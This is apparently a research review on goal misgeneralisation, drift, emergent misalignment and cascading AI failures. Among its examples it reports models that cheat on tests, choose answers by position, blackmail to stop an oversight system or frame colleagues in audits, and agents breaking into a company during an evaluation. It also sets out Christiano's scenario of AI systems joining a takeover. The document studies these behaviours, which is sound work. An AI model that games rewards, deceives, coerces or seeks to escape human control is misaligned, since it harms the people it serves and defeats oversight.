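In Monster Gridworld, the agent causes the shift. The world is a 14-by-14 grid containing five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it can't rely on outrunning them. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the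 monsters are gone.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. Some monsters almost always remain during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on short episodes nearly always had a use for shields. In the longer test, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields worthless. The 25-step agent still kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than the 200-step agent. The 100-step agent had met monster-free worlds in training and behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

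The feedback was correct throughout, since no agent ever earned a point for a shield. The 25-step agent had also eaten some apples in training and earned points for them, so its data was enough to identify the intended goal. But always preferring shields barely lowered its score, because monsters were nearly always present. The agent learned something between the two goals and still ate some apples after the monsters had gone, which suggests that goal misgeneralisation can be a matter of degree.

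The agent's skill also helped cause the shift. An agent that was bad at collecting shields would have left the monsters alive, so its world would have stayed like the one it trained in. A fraud filter could likewise drive most fraudsters away and then keep blocking unusual but honest payments. The experimenters also contributed to the result by stopping training at 25 steps and running the test for 200. The comparison with real deployment is still fair, because companies often use a system for far longer than it was tested.

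### Tree Gridworld

Tree Gridworld has no separate test. The agent learns continually in a world that nobody resets, so at any moment its training data are everything it has experienced so far. It earns 1 point for each tree it chops down, on a grid of 10 by 10 squares that starts with ten trees. If $n$ trees are standing and $n$ is below ten, the chance that a new one appears in a given step is

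$$r = \max\left(r_{\min},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right), \qquad r_{\min} = 10^{-6}.$$

This chance is about 29% with nine trees standing, 22% with five and 9% with one. With none, a new tree takes a million steps on average to appear. To get the most points over the long run, an agent should therefore chop less when trees are scarce.

Shah and colleagues ran the agent in 256 copies of this world at once. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the forest stayed near ten trees. During this period, every improvement in its chopping earned it more reward. The goals "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" would have led to much the same behaviour, because the agent was too clumsy to endanger the forest. Once it became good enough at chopping, it felled every tree in most of the copies, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time.

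The agent eventually learned to chop less when few trees remained. The researchers tested saved versions of it in forests of different sizes and compared them with a random agent and a greedy one. Around its first peak in reward, the agent still chopped noticeably more than the random agent when only one to three trees remained. Later it left such small forests alone, and the trees recovered. By the end, it chopped freely only when at least seven trees were standing, and the forest usually had between six and nine.

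This recovery depended on $r_{\min}$. If all 256 copies were bare, a tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps, which gave the agent a little new experience to learn from. When the researchers set $r_{\min}$ to zero, the forest never grew back, so the agent had no trees left to earn reward from, even though the reward was still correct.

The agent may have had the right goal but not known how slowly trees grow back. It had hardly any experience of scarcity before the first collapse, and an agent that wanted the most trees over the long run but expected quick regrowth would have done the same thing. The paper's definitions can't distinguish these cases, because they refer only to behaviour and to what a little tuning could change. The distinction matters because an ignorant agent needs information about regrowth, which an agent with the wrong goal might ignore.

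### Conditions that never varied

In both gridworlds, the agent's actions changed a condition that had rarely varied during training. Shah and colleagues call conditions that never vary in training "fixed features."

A learned goal can come to depend on background conditions that stayed fixed during training. Suppose the right action depends on the details of a case, $x$, and on a background condition, $z$, which had the same value $z_0$ throughout training. Any rule $h(x, z)$ that gives the right action when $z = z_0$ then gets a perfect training score, whatever it does for other values of $z$. More data from the same period won't show which of these rules fail when $z$ changes, because $z$ equals $z_0$ in all of it.

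The paper's example is an assistant that keeps trying to book restaurants during the pandemic. In an invented conversation, Alice asks for a video call, but the assistant reminds her how much she has been missing the curry at a certain restaurant. When she says she would rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

The assistant in this story knows what Alice wants. If its only problem had been not knowing about the pandemic, it would have booked a restaurant, then arranged the call once Alice corrected it. Because it is still skilled at persuasion after the change, it is worse than a scheduler that had stopped working.

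However, the story needs stronger assumptions than the gridworlds do. Alice must have sometimes said no to a restaurant before 2020, perhaps because she had a cold. If the assistant got good feedback only when it accepted her refusal, its training would have contained evidence against the restaurant goal. The assistant also has to go against an explicit request, which is a bigger step than continuing an old habit, and none of the gridworld agents had to do that.

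The economy has fixed features too, such as which goods are scarce. Langosco and colleagues tested a change in scarcity with a game called Keys and Chests. The agent collects keys in a maze and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the agent's reward. The researchers then reversed the ratio. The agent usually went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

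Mass use of AI could reverse scarcities in a similar way. Suppose a manager's agent learned its job when drafting a report took days and checking it took an hour. It might learn to treat drafts as valuable and collect as many as it could. Once software can write a draft in seconds, the scarce resource is people to check the drafts, and collecting more unread ones is of little use.

### A purchasing agent: a constructed example

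This invented example shows how a market could expose a wrong goal. A company trains an agent to choose between two suppliers for each order, only one of which is reliable. The agent earns 1 point if the goods arrive as promised and 0 if they don't, which is exactly what the company wants. It can see each supplier's customer reviews and delivery records. We assume that anyone who reads the records carefully can always identify the reliable supplier.

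In 95 of 100 training pairs, the supplier with the better reviews is the reliable one. After sellers start using their own agents to write reviews, this is true in 55 of 100 pairs.

| Rule for choosing | Right choices per 100 in training | Right choices per 100 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Better reviews | 95 | 55 |
| Better delivery record | 100 | 100 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 |

If the agent learned "prefer good reviews", it now chooses wrongly in 45 of 100 cases. It is still capable of the intended task, because it can read a delivery record and a short round of extra training would teach it to rely on one. Its behaviour is perfectly consistent with choosing well-reviewed suppliers but no longer consistent with choosing reliable ones. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, the share of distinguishing situations has risen from $\alpha = 0.05$ to $\beta = 0.45$.

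Purchasing agents may also have helped cause this shift, because sellers gain more from writing reviews themselves when more buyers rely on them. If thousands of companies use such agents, each adds only a little to this incentive, so the shift is collective.

The damage in the example is limited, since the agent still does slightly better than a coin toss. It would do worse than a coin toss only if false reviews helped unreliable suppliers more than reliable ones. That is plausible, because suppliers that deliver late need them more. If the better-reviewed supplier were the reliable one in only 30 of 100 pairs, the agent would choose the wrong supplier in the other 70, and a company would do better choosing at random.

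### What five exceptions can teach

In five of the 100 training pairs, the better-reviewed supplier failed to deliver and the agent earned nothing, which was evidence against the review rule. Several things determine whether these five cases would be enough to teach the agent the intended goal.

Whether this happens depends partly on how close to perfect the training has to get. The review rule earns 0.95 points per order and the record rule earns 1, so a training method that stops once it is within 0.05 of the best possible result could stop at either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and training can stop within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result, then whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy that fully pursues the proxy in deployment still counts as good enough in training. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible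 but doesn't give its probability.

They also measured how many distinguishing levels agents needed in practice. With ordinary training, agents in two gridworlds went on pursuing the proxy until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In a third gridworld, about 1% was enough, and in CoinRun 2% was. The purchasing agent's 5% lies between these thresholds, so experience with games doesn't predict which rule it would learn. (They also tested existing methods that train more on levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible score, and these usually needed fewer distinguishing levels.)

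The amount of training matters as well as the percentage. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, analyse an idealised learner that balances a policy's regret, meaning how far its reward falls short of the best possible, against its complexity. After $n$ examples, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of roughly

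$$nG + \lambda \log n,$$

where $G$ is the regret and $\lambda$ measures complexity. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple policy with some regret can win at first and lose later. The change comes at a critical number of examples $n^*$, which satisfies

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

$\delta\lambda$ is the extra complexity of the better policy, and $\delta G$ is the regret it avoids. For the purchasing agent, $\delta G$ is 0.05. If we assume, for illustration, that $\delta\lambda$ is 5, the critical number is about 650 orders. The learner would still favour reviews after 100 orders but would favour delivery records after 1,000, even though 5% of pairs were informative in both cases. If only 1% of pairs were informative, the critical number would be about 4,200 orders.

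The formula is an approximation for large $n$, and nobody has established exactly how this idealised learner relates to ordinary training. But Elliott and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a gridworld where a mouse looks for cheese that is often in the top-left corner. The agent first learned to move up and left regardless of where the cheese was. It learned to go straight to the cheese only later, after sudden drops in regret and rises in measured complexity.

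Some cues are also easier for a network to use than others. A review score is a single number, while a delivery record might be a long table of dates. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) finds that a network can rely on a feature that is easier to use, or more "available", over one that predicts the answer better. An agent might therefore rely on the reviews even though the records are a better guide.

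*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes a similar case with photographs of birds. In the training set, 95% of the water birds appear in front of water and 95% of the land birds in front of land. In the test set, only half of the birds appear in front of the matching background, so the background doesn't help identify them. The network's answers on the test set agreed more closely with a label based on the shortcut than with the true label. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers chose the shortcut label after seeing the network's answers.

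Analysis of simpler networks suggests that this happens because a pattern shared by most training examples dominates early learning and still strongly influences the network's output after training ends.

The purchasing agent could get a perfect training score without having learned the right goal. As Lim and colleagues note, a network can fit the exceptional cases in its training data almost perfectly and still get new cases of the same kind wrong. The agent might learn "prefer good reviews, except for these five suppliers". Or, if all five exceptions involved frozen food, it might learn to check delivery records only for frozen food. It would probably learn more from five varied exceptions than from five similar ones.

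Whether the review rule counts as a misgeneralised goal is debatable, since it got five training pairs wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes goal misgeneralisation as learning an unintended goal that is "consistent with the training data". A strict reading would exclude the purchasing agent, and probably the shield collector in Monster Gridworld too. Shah and colleagues require only that the system performs well in training, so their definition can include both.

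### How often this happens

Most of the evidence so far comes from small games, many of which researchers built to produce the failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin to explain the idea. Shah and colleagues say their designed examples provide little information about how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice. They suggest estimating what fraction of fixed features cause it when varied, which would be much closer to the evidence needed for the second premise.

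Researchers found one case in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could learn the order by following a partner. During training, the partner was always right. When the researchers paired the agent with a partner that was always wrong, it kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could see the penalties it was collecting. Nobody had designed the agent to fail this way, but the researchers had to supply the misleading partner.

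Image classifiers have also learned proxies that occurred in real data without anyone planting them. One program for judging skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Another, for detecting pneumonia, gave more positive results for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. Shah and colleagues interpret both as cases of goal misgeneralisation, though a classifier that relies on rulers has fewer skills to misuse than an agent that can plan and act. These examples don't show how common such proxies are, because people are much more likely to report a ruler that caused a classifier to make mistakes than the many background details that made no difference.

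The game-playing agents also learned only one task, from scratch. A language model is trained on text about pandemics, shortages and fake reviews before anyone gives it a job, and that background might make the intended goal easier to learn.

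## What language-model agents do in unfamiliar conditions

In 2023 there was little evidence outside laboratory demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system learns the wrong goal from correct feedback. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence of specification gaming, but its examples of goal misgeneralisation were few and open to interpretation. None of them came from a deployed system, and the review found no case that had caused real harm.

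Hadshar also pointed out that researchers can observe what a system does but not which goal it has learned, if it has one. In practice, goal failures and capability failures are often hard to tell apart. The skin-lesion program that relied on rulers, for example, would look inaccurate to its users. They would be unlikely to keep using it, which limits the harm it can do.

The evidence for the argument's third premise, that capabilities survive a change in the world better than goals do, therefore came mostly from small games such as CoinRun. Researchers have since run relevant experiments on language models. Whether these support the premise depends on whether the feedback was correct, whether the system stayed competent, and whether a single goal explains its behavior.

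### Correct rewards and the wrong answer

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained ten language models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems. They always put the right answer at option A and rewarded the models for choosing it. Every reward went to a correct answer, but a model could earn as much by always choosing A as by solving the problems. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. As a control, they trained the same models on the same problems with shuffled options.

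In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, this is the dangerous kind of shift. The right answer was always A in the always-A training, so no training problem distinguished answering correctly from choosing A. About three quarters of the test problems did, because their right answer was B, C or D. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 67% of the test problems right after the control training. After the always-A training, it got 26% right and chose A 99% of the time.

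The models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, so the researchers could check whether they still knew how to solve the problems. In one case, a model correctly worked out that one carton of juice cost $2 more than another, but chose option A, which was 3, instead of option D, which was 2. The table gives the share of all test problems on which a model reached the right answer in its reasoning but chose a wrong option. A second language model judged the reasoning, and a stricter automatic check looked only at the final number.

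| Model (billions of parameters) | Control training, judge | Always-A training, judge | Always-A training, number check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 11.4% | 42.7% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 5.7% | 65.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 4.0% | 10.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 2.5% | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 2.2% | 29.1% | 15.6% |

After the always-A training, the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the table chose the wrong answer on 74% of the problems. Its reasoning was right in between 39% and 58% of those cases, depending on the check. The control version got 67% of all problems right. By this rough estimate, the always-A training may have reduced the model's mathematical ability, but by much less than the fall in its score suggests.

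A single rule, choosing option A whether or not that option is harmful, also explains nearly all of this model's behaviour. Mishra and colleagues asked the model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when killing was option A, compared with 4% for the control, and never chose killing when it was option B.

This is the closest match to Shah and colleagues' definition among the language-model experiments described here, but "choose A" is a very minimal goal, and Langosco and colleagues might count the model as a device with no objective. The training set was also the most extreme possible, with no exceptions to the shortcut, and even then the larger Qwen2.5 models were mostly unaffected. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the Llama model with 8 billion parameters was affected much more than the Qwen2.5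 model with 7 billion.

### Goal drift over long tasks

A language-model agent usually gets its immediate goal from written instructions. Goal drift occurs when the agent departs from that goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report*, using a simulated investment fund. The instructions told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both aims. News articles and e-mails then argued for the other aim but never ordered the agent to change its goal.

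The drift score compares the agent's investments under pressure with those it makes without pressure. If it puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with pressure, it scores 0.2. When the instructions simply gave profit as the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Telling the agent to pursue its goal and ignore everything else reduced the drift in every case.

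The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, values that developers train into models. Some of the drift may therefore have been models returning to behavior that training had rewarded, rather than losing a goal.

In a harder version, the agent had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to minimising emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when the first phase lasted only 16 trading quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, though after the longest first phases it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold.

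To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the agents had not simply lost track of old instructions. When they replaced the agents' own earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

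Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters in any of the newer models it tested. When each model took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

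In another test, the agents took over a fund that should have switched to pursuing profit but still held low-emission stocks. Most of them put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the old ones, although they were instructed to use the whole budget. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift. It could also be a capability failure, since the agents identified the right goal but only partly carried it out. If so, the agents retained the goal better than the competence to pursue it, which is the opposite of what the premise predicts.

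An agent with a low drift score can still behave badly. In a simulated emergency room, agents had instructions to put insured patients first, but faced pressure from patients' deaths and messages from the administration to put the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first.

Both studies used agents that companies had already trained, and outsiders don't know exactly what feedback those companies used. The results therefore can't show whether a goal learned from correct feedback persists when conditions change. They show that an agent can still use its tools and trade stocks while its aim changes. That change may have more to do with copying recent behaviour than with any stable goal of the agent's own.

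### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model, or briefly training it further, on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and co-workers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

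Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, produced it by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%. The effect is not universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a 23.1 percentage point increase for GPT-4o on a test of deception, but cites an earlier study that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code.

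A control experiment used the same insecure code but changed the requests to give an educational reason for it. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the resulting models still wrote insecure code about as often, but they didn't become broadly misaligned under their usual instructions. They showed some misalignment when the instructions said the user was teaching a cybersecurity class.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1. After being trained on a mix of insecure code and examples of good behaviour, the model seemed aligned in standard tests, however much insecure code the mix contained. But when its instructions mentioned coding, it gave more misaligned answers the more insecure code it had been trained on. The model behaved worst when conditions resembled its training, whereas the fault in CoinRun appeared when conditions differed from training.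 A test in unfamiliar conditions could therefore miss the fault in DeepSeek-V3.1.

Emergent misalignment does not meet the definition of goal misgeneralisation, because the training examples themselves showed the model behaving badly. A single goal probably does not explain it either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would produce bad answers. A model that had acquired a single malicious goal would probably misbehave wherever that goal applied, not in a pattern that depended on its earlier state.

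The fine-tuned models seem to keep much of what they had learned before. In the experiment with financial data, the researchers took an internal pattern associated with honesty from the original Llama model and added it to the fine-tuned model's activity. This reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%, which suggests that the fine-tuned model still represented honesty in much the same way but relied on it less.

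### Learning to cheat on tests

In those experiments, people supplied the bad answers, but in reinforcement learning a model can develop bad behaviour because a faulty reward reinforces it. Jose and Stastny studied this in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), with an experiment based on earlier work at the AI company Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, and gave the model hints about how to pass the tests by cheating. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

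The researchers then scored the models on ten measures of misalignment, mostly from conversations with an automated auditor. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules so that the firm would expand the AI's role. Five training runs produced cheating models with average scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained on a version in which the cheats didn't work were less misaligned.

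Another group of models received rewards for the same cheating, but their training instructions said that cheating was acceptable here. They also learned to cheat, yet their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned it. The reward alone therefore doesn't explain the wider misbehaviour, which also depended on whether the instructions allowed the cheating. Such instructions may not help every model, since an earlier replication by the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from them.

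Jose and Stastny also tried to change the meaning of cheating for the model before the reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way to find flaws. The model then praised such cheating and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, all higher than those of any model not trained on the documents. What a model says about its values may therefore be a poor guide to how it will generalise. The study covers only one model and one training environment, and the researchers note that a larger or better-designed set of documents might work.

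The feedback in this experiment was plainly wrong, so the cheating resulted from misspecification. Misspecification alone doesn't explain the blackmail and the framing, because training had rewarded neither. The researchers didn't report whether the models became worse programmers, but the models remained competent enough to act on these opportunities.

One possible explanation is that the models learned to pursue whatever an evaluator measures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models trained on low-stakes examples of cheating found new ways to cheat elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This would explain why models cheat on new tests, but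 not why a model would frame a colleague when no test score was at stake.

### Consistent errors and random ones

A system can also fail without pursuing any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often this happens by giving a model the same task many times and dividing its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Suppose a purchasing agent should spend exactly $100. If it always spends $110, its mean squared error is 100, all of it from bias. If it spends $90 half the time and $110 the other half, its mean squared error is also 100, but its average spending is correct, so all the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It would be low for a system that consistently pursued the wrong goal and high for one that failed differently each time.

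Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, longer ones were more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate, so the pattern was not only due to harder questions needing more reasoning.

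Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The models learned the goal sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably, which is again evidence against the premise.

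Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But their tests didn't break a pattern from training, as the shuffled maths problems did. The model that chose A 99% of the time on those problems would have had an incoherence close to zero. Ordinary hard questions may therefore reveal little about how a model behaves when a shortcut it has learned stops working. They also caution that they believe their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification of the training objective. Where the objective is wrong, they expect that fault to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will pursue the objective more accurately.

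The effect of incoherent errors also depends on how many systems are at work. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from the same model reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. Suppose that each of five hundred lending agents sets interest rates with a random error of 2 percentage points (standard deviation) and a shared bias of half a point. For one agent, variance is $2^2 = 4$ and squared bias is $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so incoherence (variance as a share of their sum) is 94%. If the random errors are independent, the variance of the average rate across all five hundred is $4/500 = 0.008$, and incoherence falls to 3%. Almost all of the remaining error in the average rate comes from the shared bias.

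Averaging helps only when errors can cancel out. If one agent permanently deletes a company's records, they are lost even if the other 499 agents behaved well that day.

### Broad training and reasoning

Language models may cope with a changed world better than the gridworld agents did, because their broad training holds fewer features of the world fixed. They can also read about a change after it happens and work out what it implies. For example, a purchasing agent that learns many reviews are now false could check delivery records instead, without further training.

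Newer models held to their goals under pressure that had caused drift in older ones. Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's instructions halfway through a task, from maximising profits to minimising emissions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, but the version that reasons before acting usually succeeded.

But reasoning helps only if the model acts on it. The models in the maths experiment often reached the right answer and then chose A, and several trading agents recognised the right goal but failed to follow it. In both cases, a person who read only the reasoning would have expected a better outcome.

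Broad pretraining can also contribute to the problem. Jose and Stastny think that their models had already learned from pretraining text to associate cheating with wider misbehaviour, and that this association turned a narrow fault into a broad one. Training on artificial documents created a new association between cheating and a particular style of ethical reasoning, but did not override the existing one. Similarly, if mass use of AI changed what a familiar sign implies, a model might describe the change correctly but still act on the old association.

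None of these experiments tested an agent in an economy that AI had changed. The investment fund comes closest, but the pressure on its agent came from prewritten messages, not from a market that other AI agents had altered. A more direct test could use records like those from Freelancer.com. Researchers could train a hiring agent on applications from 2021, reward it only when the worker it chose went on to do good work, and then give it applications from 2024. If it kept favouring tailored letters, how much retraining it needed would indicate whether its goal or its competence had failed. However, only hired workers have ratings, so the researchers would often not know how well the agent's chosen worker would have done.

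## How one system's failure can spread to others

A hiring agent that keeps favouring tailored letters harms one employer and the people who apply there. If competitors choose staff in other ways, the employer will eventually notice that they are doing better and can copy them. Mass deployment weakens this protection. If the competitors use agents with the same flaw, a single change can make all the agents fail at once (a common cause). One system's failure can also create the unfamiliar conditions in which others fail (contagion).

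Harm can spread even when every system works as intended. Trivedi and colleagues imagine an evening in San Francisco in 2027 when competing reservation agents make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' agents respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. Each agent meets its own objective, but fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

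### From a local shock to a general failure

The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes how failure can spread from one automated system to others. He assumes that society has come to depend on so many of these systems that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which a large number fail together.

1. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes a local shock.
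2. A few automated systems go wrong in the unusual conditions.
3. Their failures turn the shock into a larger disturbance.
4. The disturbance takes more systems further from their training distribution, and some of them fail and add to it.
5. People make matters worse, because they are afraid and the incentives that normally guide them have broken down.

Suppose a flood closes a large port. Routing agents that learned from brief closures send all the freight to the next port, which becomes congested. Purchasing agents that rely on delivery records cancel their contracts with good suppliers whose deliveries are now late. Lending agents then refuse those suppliers credit because they are losing customers. By the time the port reopens, some of the suppliers have gone out of business, although nothing was wrong with them before the flood.

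In Shah and colleagues' version, the chain starts with a change in a feature that stayed fixed throughout training. The flood would fit this version if no port in the training data had closed for more than a few days.

Neither kind of chain requires goal misgeneralisation, so a cascade by itself is not evidence that capabilities survive a change better than goals do. A routing program that crashed would also delay the freight, and the purchasing agents would react the same way. Wrong goals might still do more damage, because people notice a crash quickly, whereas a program that keeps issuing plausible orders may go unnoticed for weeks.

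### Systems that exploit the breakdown

Christiano separately claims that training may produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would behave well as long as that was the best way to gain influence. Once society could no longer recover from a widespread failure, the system would do better by securing its position in the aftermath. He thinks his scenario differs from an ordinary accident mainly because people would afterwards face capable systems that they probably couldn't remove.

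In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) explained how misbehaviour might spread from one AI system to others. One misbehaving system is usually not a problem, because other AI systems would oppose it or alert people. Each system therefore has reason to behave well while it expects the others to do so. But if a war weakened people's ability to respond, a few systems might judge that a takeover would succeed. Their misbehaviour would make success look more likely to the other systems, which might then join in, as people do in a revolt.

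This chain spreads through expectations. The systems that join it understand their new conditions well, so training on a wider range of conditions would not prevent it, though such training might prevent the failures in the port example. Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put the probability of such outcomes at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely. The market episodes described below provide evidence about contagion but not about influence-seeking.

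### A simple branching model

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows why a small change in how easily failures spread can matter so much. Suppose that each failure directly causes $R$ further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to $R$ failures in the next round, $R^2$ in the round after that, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

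$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

The expected total is 2 when $R$ is 0.5, 10 when $R$ is 0.9 and 100 when $R$ is 0.99. When $R$ is 1 or more, it is infinite.

Suppose that each failure disturbs 20 other systems and that each of those has a 3% chance of failing. $R$ is then 0.6, and the expected total number of failures is 2.5. If the chance rises to 4.5%, $R$ becomes 0.9 and the expected total becomes 10. Increasing each system's chance of failure by half therefore makes the expected cascade four times as large.

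The model assumes that $R$ stays constant, that each failure spreads independently of the others, that there is always another system left to fail, and that nobody intervenes. None of these assumptions holds in real cascades. An economy has a limited number of systems, so a cascade can't grow forever. People usually intervene, which lowers $R$. But a system that could cope with one failed supplier may not cope with three, so $R$ can rise as failures accumulate.

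Chain lengths also vary widely around the average. If the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events, more than half of all chains at $R = 0.9$ end after one or two failures. A few very long chains bring the average up to 10. A country could therefore see many small incidents and conclude that failures hardly spread, even though $R$ was close to 1.

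### Shared models and shared mistakes

When one system fails and passes a similar situation to another, the second is more likely to fail if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that each fails in 5% of unusual situations. If their errors are independent, the second also fails in 5% of the cases where the first does. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, it fails in a share

$$0.05 + 0.95\rho$$

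of those cases.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this correlation between AI agents that answered forecasting questions and found that it averaged 0.68 for agents using the same language model. At that value, the second system would fail in about 70% of the cases where the first did. If each failure passed the same situation to ten systems, $R$ would rise from 0.5 to about 7. This calculation uses a correlation from forecasting and assumes that the situation reaches each system unchanged, so it shows only how strong the effect could be.

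The same correlation limits the protection that extra copies provide. For averages, $n$ equally correlated forecasters are worth

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which comes to about 1.4 for ten agents at $\rho = 0.68$. In the experiment, a market of ten honest agents got 67.6% of the questions right, which was no better than the 70.2% that a single agent managed.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong.

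| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This means that when a more accurate model fails, a rival model is a weaker safeguard. It doesn't mean that more accurate models fail together more often overall, because they make fewer mistakes.

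Kim and colleagues then used 20 language models to rank real CVs for simulated employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews ($0.75^{20}$). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used one model for the same job, the figure would be 75%. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuited to the job, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has few other chances.

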